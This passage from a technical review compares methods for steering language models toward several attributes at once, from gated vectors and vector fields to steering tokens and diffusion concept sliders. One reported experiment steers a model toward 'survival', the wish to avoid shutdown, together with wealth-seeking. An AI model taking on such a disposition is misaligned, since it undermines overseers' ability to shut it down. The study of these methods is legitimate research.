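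For each attribute, MAT-Steer learns a vector θ and a gate G that, like ORBIT's, sets the vector's coefficient for each token. With a for one token's activation, taken from the output of the attention block at a single layer, the steered activation is

a' = a + Σ Gₜ(a)θₜ, with Gₜ(a) = σ(wₜ · a + bₜ)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a gate near 0 barely changes the token's activation and a gate near 1 adds nearly all of the vector. Training sets θ, w and b for all attributes together. After adding the vectors, MAT-Steer scales a' back to the length of a. It steers only the tokens of the user's question.

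The loss, which training makes as small as possible, has four terms:

L = L(match) + λ₁L(preserve) + λ₂L(sparse) + λ₃L(orthogonal)

The matching term compares activations from good answers with activations from bad answers after steering. For each attribute it is

average k(good, good) + average k(steered, steered) − 2 × average k(good, steered)

where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/8) measures how close two activations are. At a distance of 2 it is 0.61, and at a distance of 6 it is 0.01. The term is zero when the steered activations have the same distribution as the good ones, and it doesn't require a good and a bad answer to the same question.

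Matching whole distributions is stricter than matching averages. If the good activations lie at 3 and 5 and the bad ones at 0 and 4, adding 2 to both bad ones corrects their average but puts them at 2 and 6. A gate can instead move the one at 0 by 3 and the one at 4 by 1, which matches the good ones exactly.

The matching term also trains the vectors jointly, because they all act on an activation before the comparison. If the bias vector pushes untruthful activations further from the truthful ones, the matching term for truthfulness rises and training corrects for it.

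The other three terms limit the steering:

- L(preserve) adds up the squared gate values on good activations, so that a gate stays nearly closed where its attribute needs no correction.
- L(sparse) adds up the gate values on bad activations, so that only the most useful vectors act on each token. Nguyen and colleagues expect this to set many gates to zero, but σ never quite reaches zero, so the gates can only become very small.
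- L(orthogonal) adds up the squared cosine similarities between the vectors.

The loss can still miss some interference. L(preserve) penalizes each gate only on good examples of its own attribute, so no term directly stops the bias gate from opening on truthful answers. The loss also compares activations where the vectors are added, so it doesn't measure how later layers respond to them.

Penalizing all overlap has the same problem as orthogonalization, since some of the overlap may belong to the attributes. *MSRS* (Jiang et al., 2025) instead learns a subspace shared by the attributes and a separate subspace for each one.

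### MAT-Steer's results

Nguyen and colleagues trained MAT-Steer for truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias together, then tested each attribute on its own benchmark. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, where higher is better:

| Method | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | Toxigen (toxicity) | BBQ (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Examples in the prompt | 55.3 | 51.3 | 56.5 |
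| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| LITO, another steering method | 58.6 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

MAT-Steer leads on all three. But the other methods also learned from the combined data, and the comparison doesn't include a sum of separately made vectors, so it doesn't show how much joint training gains over plain addition. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* points out that the comparison also leaves out asking for the desired behaviors in the prompt.

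An ablation on TruthfulQA measures what the parts contribute:

| Version | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Matching only | 53.8 |
| Matching and orthogonality | 54.4 |
| Matching and preservation | 55.5 |
| Matching and sparsity | 56.7 |
| All terms, without restoring the length | 59.9 |
| All terms, with the length restored | 61.9 |

Orthogonality, the term that deals with overlap most directly, adds about half a point, which may be chance with roughly 400 test questions. The best weight found for it was also only 0.1, compared with 0.9 for preservation and sparsity. But TruthfulQA measures only one of the three attributes, so the ablation can't show whether orthogonality protected the other two.

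Nguyen and colleagues also report that MAT-Steer beats steering every token equally. This would show that the gates choose the right tokens, but the comparison seems to mix two models. The results are labeled Llama, yet the unsteered scores are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B. Two of the three scores for steering every token also match those of another steering method on Qwen.

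Learning the directions together may require only a modest amount of labelled data. With a tenth of the training data (about 33 questions for TruthfulQA), MAT-Steer scored 60.1, higher than fine-tuning scored with all of it.

In a larger test, Nguyen and colleagues steered for five attributes of good answers: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4 scored the replies on each, and the reply with the higher average won. MAT-Steer won 55.8% of the comparisons with LITO, and its margin over most of the other methods held or grew as they added attributes. But a reply can have the higher average and still score worse on one attribute. Long, complex replies also raise this average, while the insurer wants short, simple ones.

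### Much higher baselines in a second test

In October 2026, Ogasawara and colleagues tried to repeat the test with three attributes. They could not fully reproduce the data split or adapt the code, so they quoted MAT-Steer's scores next to their own results instead of rerunning it.

| Source | Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | No steering | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
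| Nguyen and colleagues | MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Ogasawara and colleagues | No steering | 63.0 | 89.0 | 59.5 |
| Ogasawara and colleagues | Plain addition, clipped | 54.0 | 81.0 | 59.0 |
| Ogasawara and colleagues | Setting positions in the new coordinates | 78.5 | 95.0 | 69.5 |

In the second test, the model without any steering already beats MAT-Steer's scores on TruthfulQA and Toxigen, on the latter by 31 points.

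The two tests probably differ in difficulty. Ogasawara and colleagues turned every question into a choice between two answers. For Toxigen, they paired a clearly toxic text with a clearly harmless one and dropped the borderline cases. They also used the instruction-tuned version of Llama, but that can't explain much of the gap, because Nguyen and colleagues also tested a chat version, and its unsteered scores were only 51.2, 50.0 and 53.1.

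Comparing the gains instead of the scores doesn't settle which method is better. On Toxigen, MAT-Steer gained 9.5 points and setting positions gained 6. In log-odds the order reverses, with gains of 0.38 and 0.85, because setting positions started at 89%, which left little room to improve. The second test didn't include MAT-Steer, so it doesn't refute the method, but it's unclear whether MAT-Steer's gains would hold when the unsteered model already does well.

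Simply adding the vectors made all three scores worse than no steering. Interference could be the cause, but the individual vectors might also be ineffective, since there were no runs of each vector alone.

### Directions that depend on the activation

MAT-Steer's gates change how strongly each vector acts on a token, but not the vector's direction. K-Steering, which Oozeer and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Linear Steering*, also changes the direction. It moves each activation along the gradient of its classifier's scores for the wanted attributes, the direction in which a small step raises those scores fastest. Because the classifier is nonlinear, this direction differs between activations.

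That flexibility is no guarantee of better steering, since K-Steering did worse than plain addition in Ghasemi and colleagues' tests.

Li, Li and Huang (2026) use the same idea in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*. They first checked whether the best direction depends on the activation. In Llama 2, they pushed each activation towards the average of its 64 nearest neighbors among examples with the attribute. For two of three attributes, this raised accuracy more than a push of the same length along a mean-difference vector. Neither push affected the third attribute, narcissism.

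In their full method, Li and colleagues train a small network for each attribute. The network gives an activation h a score f(h), which is positive if the attribute is present, and the gradient of f is the push applied to h. They train each network on ten layers at once, using a shared projection to map the layers' activations into a common 64-dimensional space, so that the pushes at different layers work together. They then steer at four of these layers. With this method, the share of questions on which the model picked the narcissistic answer rose from 50.2% to 90.2%.

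To combine attributes, they combine the scores rather than the pushes:

g(h) = −τ log Σ exp(−fᵢ(h)/τ)

When τ is small, g is close to the lowest score, so raising g means raising whichever score is lowest. The gradient of g is a weighted average of the scores' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ). If warmth scores 2, brevity scores −1 and τ is 1, brevity gets 95% of the weight.

These weights add up to 1, so two attributes with equal scores each get half the push they would get alone, unless the developer raises the overall strength. Averaging steering vectors instead of summing them causes the same dilution. The scores also need comparable scales, because otherwise the network with the largest outputs has too much influence on which attribute counts as furthest behind.

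Li and colleagues tested two pairs and one triple of attributes on Llama 2. They compared their method with CAA and with RED, which learns to rescale and shift the activations at every layer. They trained RED jointly on the pooled examples of all the attributes in a combination. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model picked the answer that matches the attribute. "Survival" is the wish to avoid being shut down.

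| Combination | Attribute | No steering | Vector field, alone | CAA, combined | RED, combined | Vector field, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Wealth-seeking | 59.4 | 86.8 | 53.2 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Pair 1 | Interest in science | 48.2 | 96.2 | 50.2 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| Pair 2 | Survival | 43.6 | 82.6 | 57.2 | 67.5 | 71.8 |
| Pair 2 | Myopia | 56.6 | 96.8 | 82.6 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Triple | Interest in science | 48.2 | 96.2 | 68.4 | 91.4 | 83.6 |
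| Triple | Survival | 43.6 | 82.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 | 72.0 |
| Triple | Myopia | 56.6 | 96.8 | 78.2 | 84.6 | 79.6 |

On average, the vector field scores only 0.4 to 2.4 points higher than RED, but its results are more balanced across attributes. When three attributes are combined, its weakest attribute reaches 72.0%, compared with 57.8% for RED, so its harmonic mean is higher (78.1 versus 74.9). One would expect this from a method that favors the attribute furthest behind.

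The directions still interfere with each other. Every attribute scores lower in combination than alone. Interest in science loses 22 points when combined with wealth-seeking but only 13 in the combination of three attributes, so the loss depends on which attributes are combined as well as how many.

It's less clear how much of the method's success comes from letting the direction vary. When Li and colleagues replaced the network with a linear one, which gives nearly the same direction everywhere, average accuracy on three attributes fell from 88.5% to 51.0%. They conclude that the nonlinearity is important, but 51.0% is about what the unsteered model scores, and an ordinary mean-difference vector, which is also fixed, reaches 65.0% on the same attributes. The linear network's direction must have been unusually poor, perhaps because it detects the attributes well but doesn't influence the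 model's answers.

### A learned "and"

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* puts the learned directions in the prompt instead of the residual stream. Each attribute gets a new token, and the model processes its vector like that of any other word. Another new token stands for "and". To ask for a short answer in German, the developer appends the tokens for "German", "and" and "short" to the question.

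Training has two stages, and the model's weights stay frozen in both. In the first, the model answers questions that come with a written instruction, such as "Answer in German". It is also given each question with the new token in place of the instruction, and training adjusts the token's vector until the two sets of output probabilities match. In the second stage, the attribute tokens stay fixed, and training adjusts only the "and" token's vector, using pairs of instructions. Because the loss compares the model's output probabilities, it covers everything the layers do with the combination, which MAT-Steer's loss does not.

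The paper tests fifteen attributes that a program can check, covering language, length, letter case and number of sentences. Four of them, including German and a length of 70 to 90 words, had their own tokens but were not used to train the "and" token. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied every attribute in a combination that contained at least one of these four.

| Method | Two attributes | Three attributes |
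|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vectors | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Attribute tokens with nothing between them | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Attribute tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Attribute tokens with the learned "and" | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Learned "and" plus written instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The learned "and" clearly does something that placing the tokens side by side does not, and it works for attributes that were absent from its training.

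The near-zero result for mean-difference vectors may come from the layer or the steering strength rather than from combining the vectors, which makes it weaker evidence against addition. The steered replies were broken, rated 1.1 out of 5 for quality, and the paper doesn't report scores for each vector alone.

The tokens' advantage over written instructions also depends on the model. Across seven models and two attributes, the tokens beat instructions by more than a point on two models, came within a point of them on four, and did worse on one. Using both was better than using instructions alone on all seven models, by 0.3 to 9.6 points.

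The order of the tokens also affects accuracy, with a difference of more than 20 points between the best and worst orders for three attributes on Qwen3-8B. A test with four attributes used a 14-billion-parameter model, with a newly trained token for answers in JSON format and the "and" token unchanged. The tokens alone reached 53.5% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for written instructions and 67.5% for both together. The gap between orders grew to 60 points.

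Training also encourages orthogonality here by penalizing any overlap between the "and" token and the attribute tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the penalty raised accuracy on new pairs from 55.2% to 70.8% when the "and" token started as the ordinary word. When it started from zero, the default, the gain was only about 2 points. Accuracy rose and fell without a pattern as the penalty's weight increased (67.6%, 65.0%, 69.1% and 63.9%), so the 2-point gain may be chance.

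For the insurer, German and a length limit are the kind of attributes this method handles. The paper did not test warmth or flattery, because no simple program can check them.

### What a new attribute costs

The methods differ most in what happens when the developer wants another attribute.

| Method | What training sets | Work for a new attribute | Extra work while running | Most attributes tested together |
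|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAT-Steer | A vector and a gate per attribute, all together | Retrain all vectors and gates | One gate and one addition per attribute, for each token of the question | 5 |
| K-Steering | One classifier for all attributes | Retrain the classifier | A gradient through the classifier at each steered token | At least 3 |
| Steering vector fields | One scoring network per attribute | Train one more network | A gradient through every network at four layers, for each generated token | 3 |
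| Steering tokens | One token per attribute, then one "and" token | Train one more token | A few more tokens in the prompt | 4 |

Vector fields and steering tokens are easier to extend than MAT-Steer because they involve less joint training. Each attribute's network or token is trained separately, and a formula or the "and" token then combines them. MAT-Steer fits all attributes together, so adding a fifth changes the optimization for the first four.

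As a compromise, the insurer could try freezing its existing MAT-Steer vectors and gates and training only the new ones. Only the new vector would then adapt to the others. Before relying on this, the insurer would have to retest the first four attributes with the new vector active.

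## Adjusting each vector's strength during generation

Even when each vector's direction is good, strengths that work for single vectors are often wrong in combination, and searching for better ones quickly becomes impractical. Kang and colleagues tried each vector at four layers and five strengths, or 20 settings per vector. Testing every combination would take 20² = 400 settings for two vectors and 20⁴ = 160,000 for the insurer's four. Even with the layers fixed, five strengths per vector make 625 settings for four attributes and almost ten million for ten. For each setting, the model has to write replies and a judge has to score them. Choosing a separate strength at each layer would multiply the work again. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) write in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* that, in practice, developers use the same coefficient at every layer.

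A fixed coefficient also keeps steering the model after the attribute has appeared. Once a reply has begun in German, the model will mostly stay in German without steering, because it continues the existing text. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to name two types of desert biome while steering it towards Italian. With a coefficient of 1 at every step, it answered in Italian, but with a coefficient of 4 it wrote nonsense made of Italian words. Steering only the first step wasn't enough. The model began with "Due", the Italian for "two", but continued as if it were the English word, writing "Due to the arid climate".

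### Setting the strength from the model's predictions

Scalena and colleagues' method, Dynamic Activation Composition, sets a new coefficient for every token. At each step of the reply, it uses a separate mean-difference vector for each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) in every layer.

At step i, the method compares two sets of next-token probabilities, p from the unsteered model and q from the same model steered with a coefficient of 2. The coefficient it then uses is

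αᵢ = min(KL(p, q), 2), with KL(p, q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

The sum includes only the most probable tokens in either set, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two sets are identical and grows as they become more different.

Suppose only "Two" and "Due" remain as candidates for the first word. If the unsteered model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the steered model 10% and 90%, the coefficient is 1.76. A few words later, the text is already in Italian, and the two models assign probabilities of 95% and 97% to the same next word. The coefficient is then about 0.01.

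The rule measures how much steering would change the next word, which isn't quite the same as whether the attribute is missing. A vector that does nothing gets a coefficient near 0 even if the reply lacks the attribute, and one that badly distorts the predictions gets the maximum. The rule also compares each attribute separately with the unsteered model, so it doesn't account for the other vectors' effects. It needs at least one extra pass through the model for every token.

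Scalena and colleagues combined a language (Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese) with either unsafe answers or an informal tone. They report that the dynamic coefficients gave the best balance of steering and fluency in most cases, even though they picked the best strength for each fixed schedule. The coefficients usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens. Prompting with four examples was worse at combining the attributes, because the model copied the examples' language and mostly ignored their unsafe or informal content.

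The fluency measure partly rewards having the attribute, though. It measures how much higher the perplexity of the reply that the model writes when the prompt contains examples is under the steered model. Lower scores are better, yet on the desert question the fluent English reply scored 26.75 and the Italian nonsense scored 5.09. The results also all come from one model.

### A gate for each vector

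Hsu and colleagues instead calculate the coefficient from the activation itself, which needs no extra pass. Their method, CLAS, keeps the steering vector d fixed and adds a gate at each layer:

h' = h + α(h)d, with α(h) = w · h + b

Training sets only w and b. If w is zero, the gate adds d with a constant coefficient of b. If d has length 1 and w = −d, the gate becomes α(h) = b − d · h, which moves every activation to position b along d, as in the position-setting method of Ogasawara and colleagues. A gate can also learn anything between these two cases, or respond to directions unrelated to d. Its output can be negative, which pushes the activation away from the attribute.

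Hsu and colleagues tested steering one attribute at a time on 11 tasks and four models, with only ten training replies per task. Gates had a higher average score than constant coefficients in every model, for vectors produced by each of three methods. In one example, a single sentiment vector made one field of a structured record more positive and another more negative, which no constant coefficient could do.

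Varying the strength isn't enough by itself. Hsu and colleagues also tested DSAS, which opens a gate according to a separately trained detector and multiplies all the gates by one tuned number. It did no better than constant steering. They suggest this is partly because one number can't suit every layer.

### Gates in combination

Gurgurov and colleagues extended CLAS to several attributes. They train each gate on 60 replies that show its attribute, so that the steered model finds those replies more probable. Left alone, the gates can shrink until they barely act, so the training loss includes an anchor penalty:

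L = L(prediction) + λ × average of (α(h) − α*)²

Here α* is a constant strength that works well for the model, and λ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the gate close to α*. Without the penalty, the average single-attribute score fell from 86.6 to 81.9 on one Llama model and from 78.6 to 75.3 on another.

The gates can then be combined in three ways:

- **Independent:** each gate stays as it was after its own training.
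- **Sequential:** one gate stays fixed, and the other trains further with both vectors active.
- **Joint:** both gates train further with both vectors active.

Joint training drops the anchor penalty but starts from the single-attribute gates. Starting from random values instead lowered the scores by 9 to 11 points on the two Llama models.

The main test used nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. It paired each of nine languages with each of 14 behaviors, such as humor, formality, refusal and toxicity, making 126 pairs. The scores are harmonic means.

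| Method | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gates | 82.5 | 77.1 to 86.6 |
| Sequential gates | 78.3 | 74.3 to 83.0 |
| Prompting | 72.4 | 63.2 to 78.5 |
| Independent gates | 64.8 | 50.8 to 73.9 |
| Constant addition | 49.6 | 24.3 to 64.7 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 | 27.1 to 66.6 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 | 25.2 to 69.1 |

The scores for single attributes give a rough idea of how much each method loses in combination. If every attribute did as well in a pair as alone, the harmonic means would average about 73 for constant addition, 77 for prompting and 82 for gates. These estimates are somewhat high because they use averages over the nine models. Constant addition scores about 24 points below its estimate, independent gates 18 and prompting 4, while the joint gates score no lower than theirs.

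Refusals pull down prompting's average here, as they probably did in Kang and colleagues' test, so the average understates how well prompting would work for the insurer. Prompting alone scored 8 for complying with harmful requests and 15 for toxicity, but 84 for humor, where gates scored 76. Prompting also scored highest in a test that left out the safety behaviors and used languages absent from the gates' training, such as Greek or Czech. It scored 79, joint gates 68 and constant addition 45. A Berlin insurer whose customers write in many languages should test for this gap.

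### What the gap between independent and joint gates means

Independent and joint gates use the same steering vectors and the same formula, but their scores differ by almost 18 points. The vectors' directions therefore can't have been the main obstacle, and their cosine similarities were low anyway, so it was the strengths that had to change.

Some of the interaction comes from the gates themselves. Suppose the brevity gate adds α₂d₂ at one layer and this push survives to the next. The German gate there reads the changed activation, so its output shifts by

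α₂(w₁ · d₂)

This shift can be large even if the German vector d₁ is orthogonal to d₂, because w₁ differs from d₁. If w₁ · d₂ is −1 and the brevity push is 3, the German coefficient drops by 3. The German gate wasn't trained to ignore a push toward brevity. Constant coefficients don't change when another vector is added.

On Gemma-2-9B, gates scored slightly higher than constant addition for single attributes (84.0 against 82.6), but independent gates scored much lower than constant addition for pairs (50.8 against 64.7).

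The 18 points reflect more than interaction, because joint gates also get an additional round of training. Gurgurov and colleagues describe the replies used in that round as showing all the attributes at once, and the independent gates never saw replies like that. However, their appendix says they reused the replies collected for the single behaviors, so it's unclear how many showed them all. Joint training also didn't help everywhere. In one model, independent gates scored 73.0 on answering without visible reasoning, while joint gates scored 64.3.

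Sequential training closes about three quarters of the gap while changing only one of the two gates. A developer may therefore be able to add an attribute without retraining the existing gates, though the test covered only pairs. Joint training took under five minutes per pair on one A100 graphics processor, so training all 45 pairs of ten attributes would take about three and a half hours per model. But each combination needs its own gates. In combinations of three attributes, jointly trained gates still scored at least 80 on every model.

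### How the gates change when they train together

On Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found that joint training made the gates act more strongly at the same places. The average product of two gates' strengths, ignoring signs, rose from 0.080 to 0.459. The share of cases in which the two gates had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%.

To measure cancellation, they divide the length of the combined push by the sum of the two separate lengths. The ratio rose from 0.765 to 0.793, which they interpret as less cancellation. But orthogonal vectors don't cancel at all, and their ratio still rises from 0.71 when they are equally strong to 0.79 when one is three times as strong as the other. The increase may only mean that one gate dominates more often.

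The opposing signs are harder to interpret. When two gates have opposite signs, one pushes away from its own attribute at that token and layer, even though the finished reply should show both. The gates may therefore do more than set how much German or brevity to add. Hsu and colleagues found that on several tasks, a trained gate could steer a model even along a random direction, although usually less well. Joint gates may work partly as a small form of fine-tuning, with the steering vectors as convenient directions to intervene along. A comparison with fine-tuning would help to show whether the vectors matter, but Gurgurov and colleagues don't include one.

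There is better evidence that constant addition pushes activations too far. Gurgurov and colleagues measured the distance, along the steering vectors, between a model's activations and those of a model prompted for both attributes. The average distance was 8.9 without steering. Constant addition increased it to 10.6, while joint gates reduced it to 4.4.

Gates also prevent much of the damage that constant addition does to general knowledge. The table adds them to the accuracies given earlier, which are averages for two Llama models and four pairs of attributes:

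| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 70.7% |
| Joint gates | 63.9% |
| Independent gates | 62.1% |
| Constant addition | 41.6% |

On the larger model, constant addition scored 32%, about the same as random guessing. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the gates, and joint training adds less than 2 points. However, the answer letter in these tests comes directly after the question, where a gate may hardly act, so the results don't show that a long, steered reply about vaccinations would be accurate.

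### Why the rankings differ between studies

Ghasemi and colleagues found that their method, ORBIT, which rotates activations towards a combined target, did better than plain addition in almost every setting. When Gurgurov and colleagues tested it, ORBIT did slightly worse than addition on average and better on only three of nine models. The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because both studies used Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For pairs of attributes, ORBIT did better on all three in the first study but only on Llama-3.1-8B in the later one.

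The studies differ in most other respects:

| | ORBIT's own study | The study of joint gates |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Tones or personality traits | A language with a style or safety behavior |
| Layers for plain addition | A few | All |
| Tuning of plain addition | For each combination | For each vector alone |
| Tuning of ORBIT's boost | For each combination | For each combination |
| Main judge | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B, with separate programs for language and safety |
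| Score | Improvement over the unsteered model | Level reached |

In the later study, the layers and the tuning should both have hurt plain addition, so they can't explain why ORBIT fell behind. The effects of adding vectors at every layer accumulate. On the Llama models, the constant coefficients ranged from 0.25 to 1. A coefficient of 0.5 at each of 32 layers could add up to 16 if the vectors at different layers pointed the same way, which is more than the typical activation length of about 12. Plain addition also kept the strengths chosen for single vectors, while ORBIT used a new boost for each pair.

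The choice of attributes is a more likely reason, since ORBIT's own study didn't steer for language. In the later study, ORBIT did better than plain addition when the target language was English (77.9 against 70.6), but worse for six of the other eight languages, including Japanese (32.6 against 42.3).

The scoring method probably matters too. For pairs of personality traits, ORBIT raised the average rating in its own study from 1.7 to 3.6 out of 10, compared with 2.2 for plain addition. ORBIT clearly does better if methods are scored by how much they raise the rating, but 3.6 out of 10 would still be a poor result if they are scored by the harmonic mean of the rating levels. The choice of judge seems to matter less, because a second judge in ORBIT's study ranked the methods for pairs in the same order.

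K-Steering, which follows the gradient of a trained classifier, had the lowest average score in both studies. But in the later study it did better than ORBIT on both Llama models, and on Aya-Expanse-8B it scored 69.1, behind only prompting and the two kinds of retrained gates. MAT-Steer, which learns its vectors and gates together, did best in its own study. When Ghasemi and colleagues tested it on pairs of traits, it scored 1.5 out of 10, compared with 1.4 for the unsteered model and 2.0 for plain addition. Gurgurov and colleagues left MAT-Steer out because they found it hard to tune and the second attribute often hardly changed.

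Each team's own method, including the joint gates, came first in that team's study. This needn't mean that anyone was unfair, since developers know how to tune their own method and naturally choose attributes it was designed for. So a method's lead in its own study is weak evidence that it will lead on the insurer's attributes.

Gurgurov and colleagues could easily test plain addition more fairly by multiplying both of its coefficients by one number, tuned for each pair as they tuned ORBIT's boost. If that raised plain addition's average from 49.6 to near the 64.8 of independent gates, much of its apparent interference would be due to excess strength.

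## Combining concept sliders in image diffusion models

Developers of image generators also combine attributes, and they too mostly do it by adding. Suppose the insurer wants pictures for a brochure and would like to adjust how old the person looks and how broadly they smile. Its image generator is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current picture, and the sampler (the procedure that runs the steps) removes some of it. In simplified form,

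xₜ₋₁ = xₜ − ε(xₜ, c) + a little fresh noise

Here xₜ is the image with t denoising steps left, c is the prompt and ε is the predicted noise. An edit can change the noise prediction, the activations inside the network, the vectors that represent the prompt, or the network's weights. Prompt Sliders change the prompt vectors. *FreeSliders* (2025), which offers training-free sliders for images, audio and video, describes them as learning an embedding for a concept and scaling its contribution up or down.

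### Adding noise predictions

Plain addition is easiest to see in the noise prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, run the network once without a prompt and once for each concept, then combine the results:

ε' = ε(x) + Σ wᵢ [ε(x, cᵢ) − ε(x)]

Each bracketed term is the difference that one concept makes, so it acts as a steering vector with coefficient wᵢ. Unlike a mean-difference vector, it depends on the current image, and the network recomputes it at every step.

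The formula comes from probability theory. If the concepts are conditionally independent given the picture, then

p(x | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ p(x) × Π [p(x | cᵢ) / p(x)]

The condition requires only that, once you can see the picture, learning that the person is old tells you nothing more about whether they wear glasses. Age and glasses can still be correlated among the people in the training pictures, and if they are, a correct sample for "old" will often include glasses, even though the insurer asked only for age.

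Liu and colleagues tested the method on CLEVR, a set of artificial scenes with simple objects. They trained a model on pictures each labeled with the position of one object, then asked it for objects at up to three positions. In a second test, the concepts were relations, such as a red cube to the left of a blue cylinder. A classifier checked 5,000 pictures per setting. The "expected" columns give the single-concept accuracy squared or cubed, which is the accuracy if each concept succeeds independently and as often as it does alone.

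| Concepts combined | Positions | Expected | Relations | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | | 60.4% | |
| 2 | 59.2% | 74.7% | 21.8% | 36.5% |
| 3 | 31.4% | 64.5% | 2.8% | 22.0% |

The method did far better on positions than the alternatives, the best of which reached 7.3% with three objects. Its performance still dropped much more than the errors on single concepts would explain. With a large text-to-image model, the prompt "a bear in a red forest" produced a red bear. Requests for one object with the shape of a bird and the color of a flower also failed. Liu and colleagues note that such failures usually happen when the objects are in the center of the picture.

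### Why summed scores can miss the target

Part of the loss could arise even if every prediction were perfect. The predicted noise is, up to a scale factor, the negative of the score, which is the direction in which the log-probability of the noisy picture rises fastest. Multiplying distributions adds their log-probabilities and therefore their scores, so the sum is exactly right for a finished picture without noise.

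But the sampler works on noisy images, where it needs the score that results from combining the distributions first and then adding noise. Summing the predictions combines distributions that already have noise added, which generally gives a different result.

Suppose a picture is a single number, and two concepts each have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying their densities gives a distribution with variance 1/2, and adding noise with variance 1 raises that to 1.5. If the noise is instead added to each concept before multiplying, each has variance 2 and their product has variance 1. The summed scores are therefore 1.5 times the correct score, so they pull the number towards 0 too strongly.

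The error builds up over the steps. If the sampler starts from heavy noise and adds fresh noise along the way, the final values have a variance of 1/3 instead of 1/2. If it starts from a variance of 100 and adds no fresh noise, the final variance is about 0.01, so it would produce almost the same image every time.

Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) also conclude in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* that the sampler, not the model, causes combinations to fail. They propose samplers based on Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that make many small random moves until the samples settle into a given distribution. In the example, the summed scores describe a distribution with variance (1 + σ²)/2 when the noise has variance σ². A sampler that settles at each noise level before moving to the next therefore reaches the correct variance of 1/2 when the noise is gone, but it needs many more passes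 through the network.

They also propose models that output an energy, which is the negative log-probability up to a constant. With an energy, the sampler can compare the probabilities of two pictures and reject a move to a much less probable one, whereas a score gives only the slope of the log-probability.

*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that the ordinary sampler is correct if each concept controls its own set of coordinates, independently of the rest, and leaves all other coordinates distributed as in a shared background. Diffusion adds noise to each coordinate separately, so a distribution that splits up this way without noise also does so at every noise level. The two concepts in the example fail this condition because they both control the same number.

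A hat and a pair of shoes nearly meet the condition because they change different pixels, but age doesn't, since it changes the skin, hair and posture together. In principle the coordinates don't have to be pixels, but the proof relies on the noise being independent across them.

### How a concept slider works

A concept slider stores an edit in the model's weights, so that the network needs only one pass per step however many attributes the developer adjusts. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train it towards this target:

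ε*(x, c) = ε(x, c) + η [ε(x, c₊) − ε(x, c₋)]

For an age slider, c is "person", c₊ is "old person" and c₋ is "young person". The frozen original model computes the right-hand side. Training adjusts an add-on until the model with the add-on predicts ε* from the prompt "person" alone.

The add-on is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. For a weight matrix W₀, it consists of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A:

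W = W₀ + αBA

The coefficient α is the position of the slider, and the user can change it without retraining. If W₀ is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, it has a million entries, while an adapter of rank 4 has 8,000.

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so for an input z the adapter adds α(a · z)b to the layer's output. The direction b is fixed and its strength depends on the input, much like the gated vectors of Hsu and colleagues. Users combine several sliders by adding their matrices, as developers also do with adapters for language models.

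Gandikota and colleagues train sliders on pairs of pictures when words don't describe an attribute well. One slider, trained on pictures with small and large eyes, increased the average eye area 2.75 times over its full range.

### Making someone older without turning their hair grey

The difference between the noise predictions for "old person" and "young person" also includes whatever else distinguishes the two groups in the model's training pictures. Suppose the insurer wants only wrinkles, but a noise prediction has two numbers, one for wrinkles and one for grey hair, and this difference is (1, 0.5).

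One correction is to measure a grey-hair direction and project it out. But the difference between "person with grey hair" and "person with dark hair" will contain some age too. If it is (0.5, 1), removing the age vector's component along it leaves

(1, 0.5) − 0.8 × (0.5, 1) = (0.6, −0.3)

The slider would lose 40% of its effect on wrinkles and darken the hair. Projection works well only if the direction it removes has little effect on age itself. This may be true of glasses, if asking for them hardly changes how old the face looks.

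Gandikota and colleagues instead name the attribute they want to keep in both prompts:

ε*(x, c) = ε(x, c) + η Σ [ε(x, c₊ with p) − ε(x, c₋ with p)], summed over the preserved concepts p

With "grey hair" and "dark hair" as the preserved concepts, the sum compares old and young people with grey hair, then old and young people with dark hair. If the model follows the prompts, each comparison gives (1, 0), which has no hair component. This is the same remedy as building a warmth vector from replies matched for flattery.

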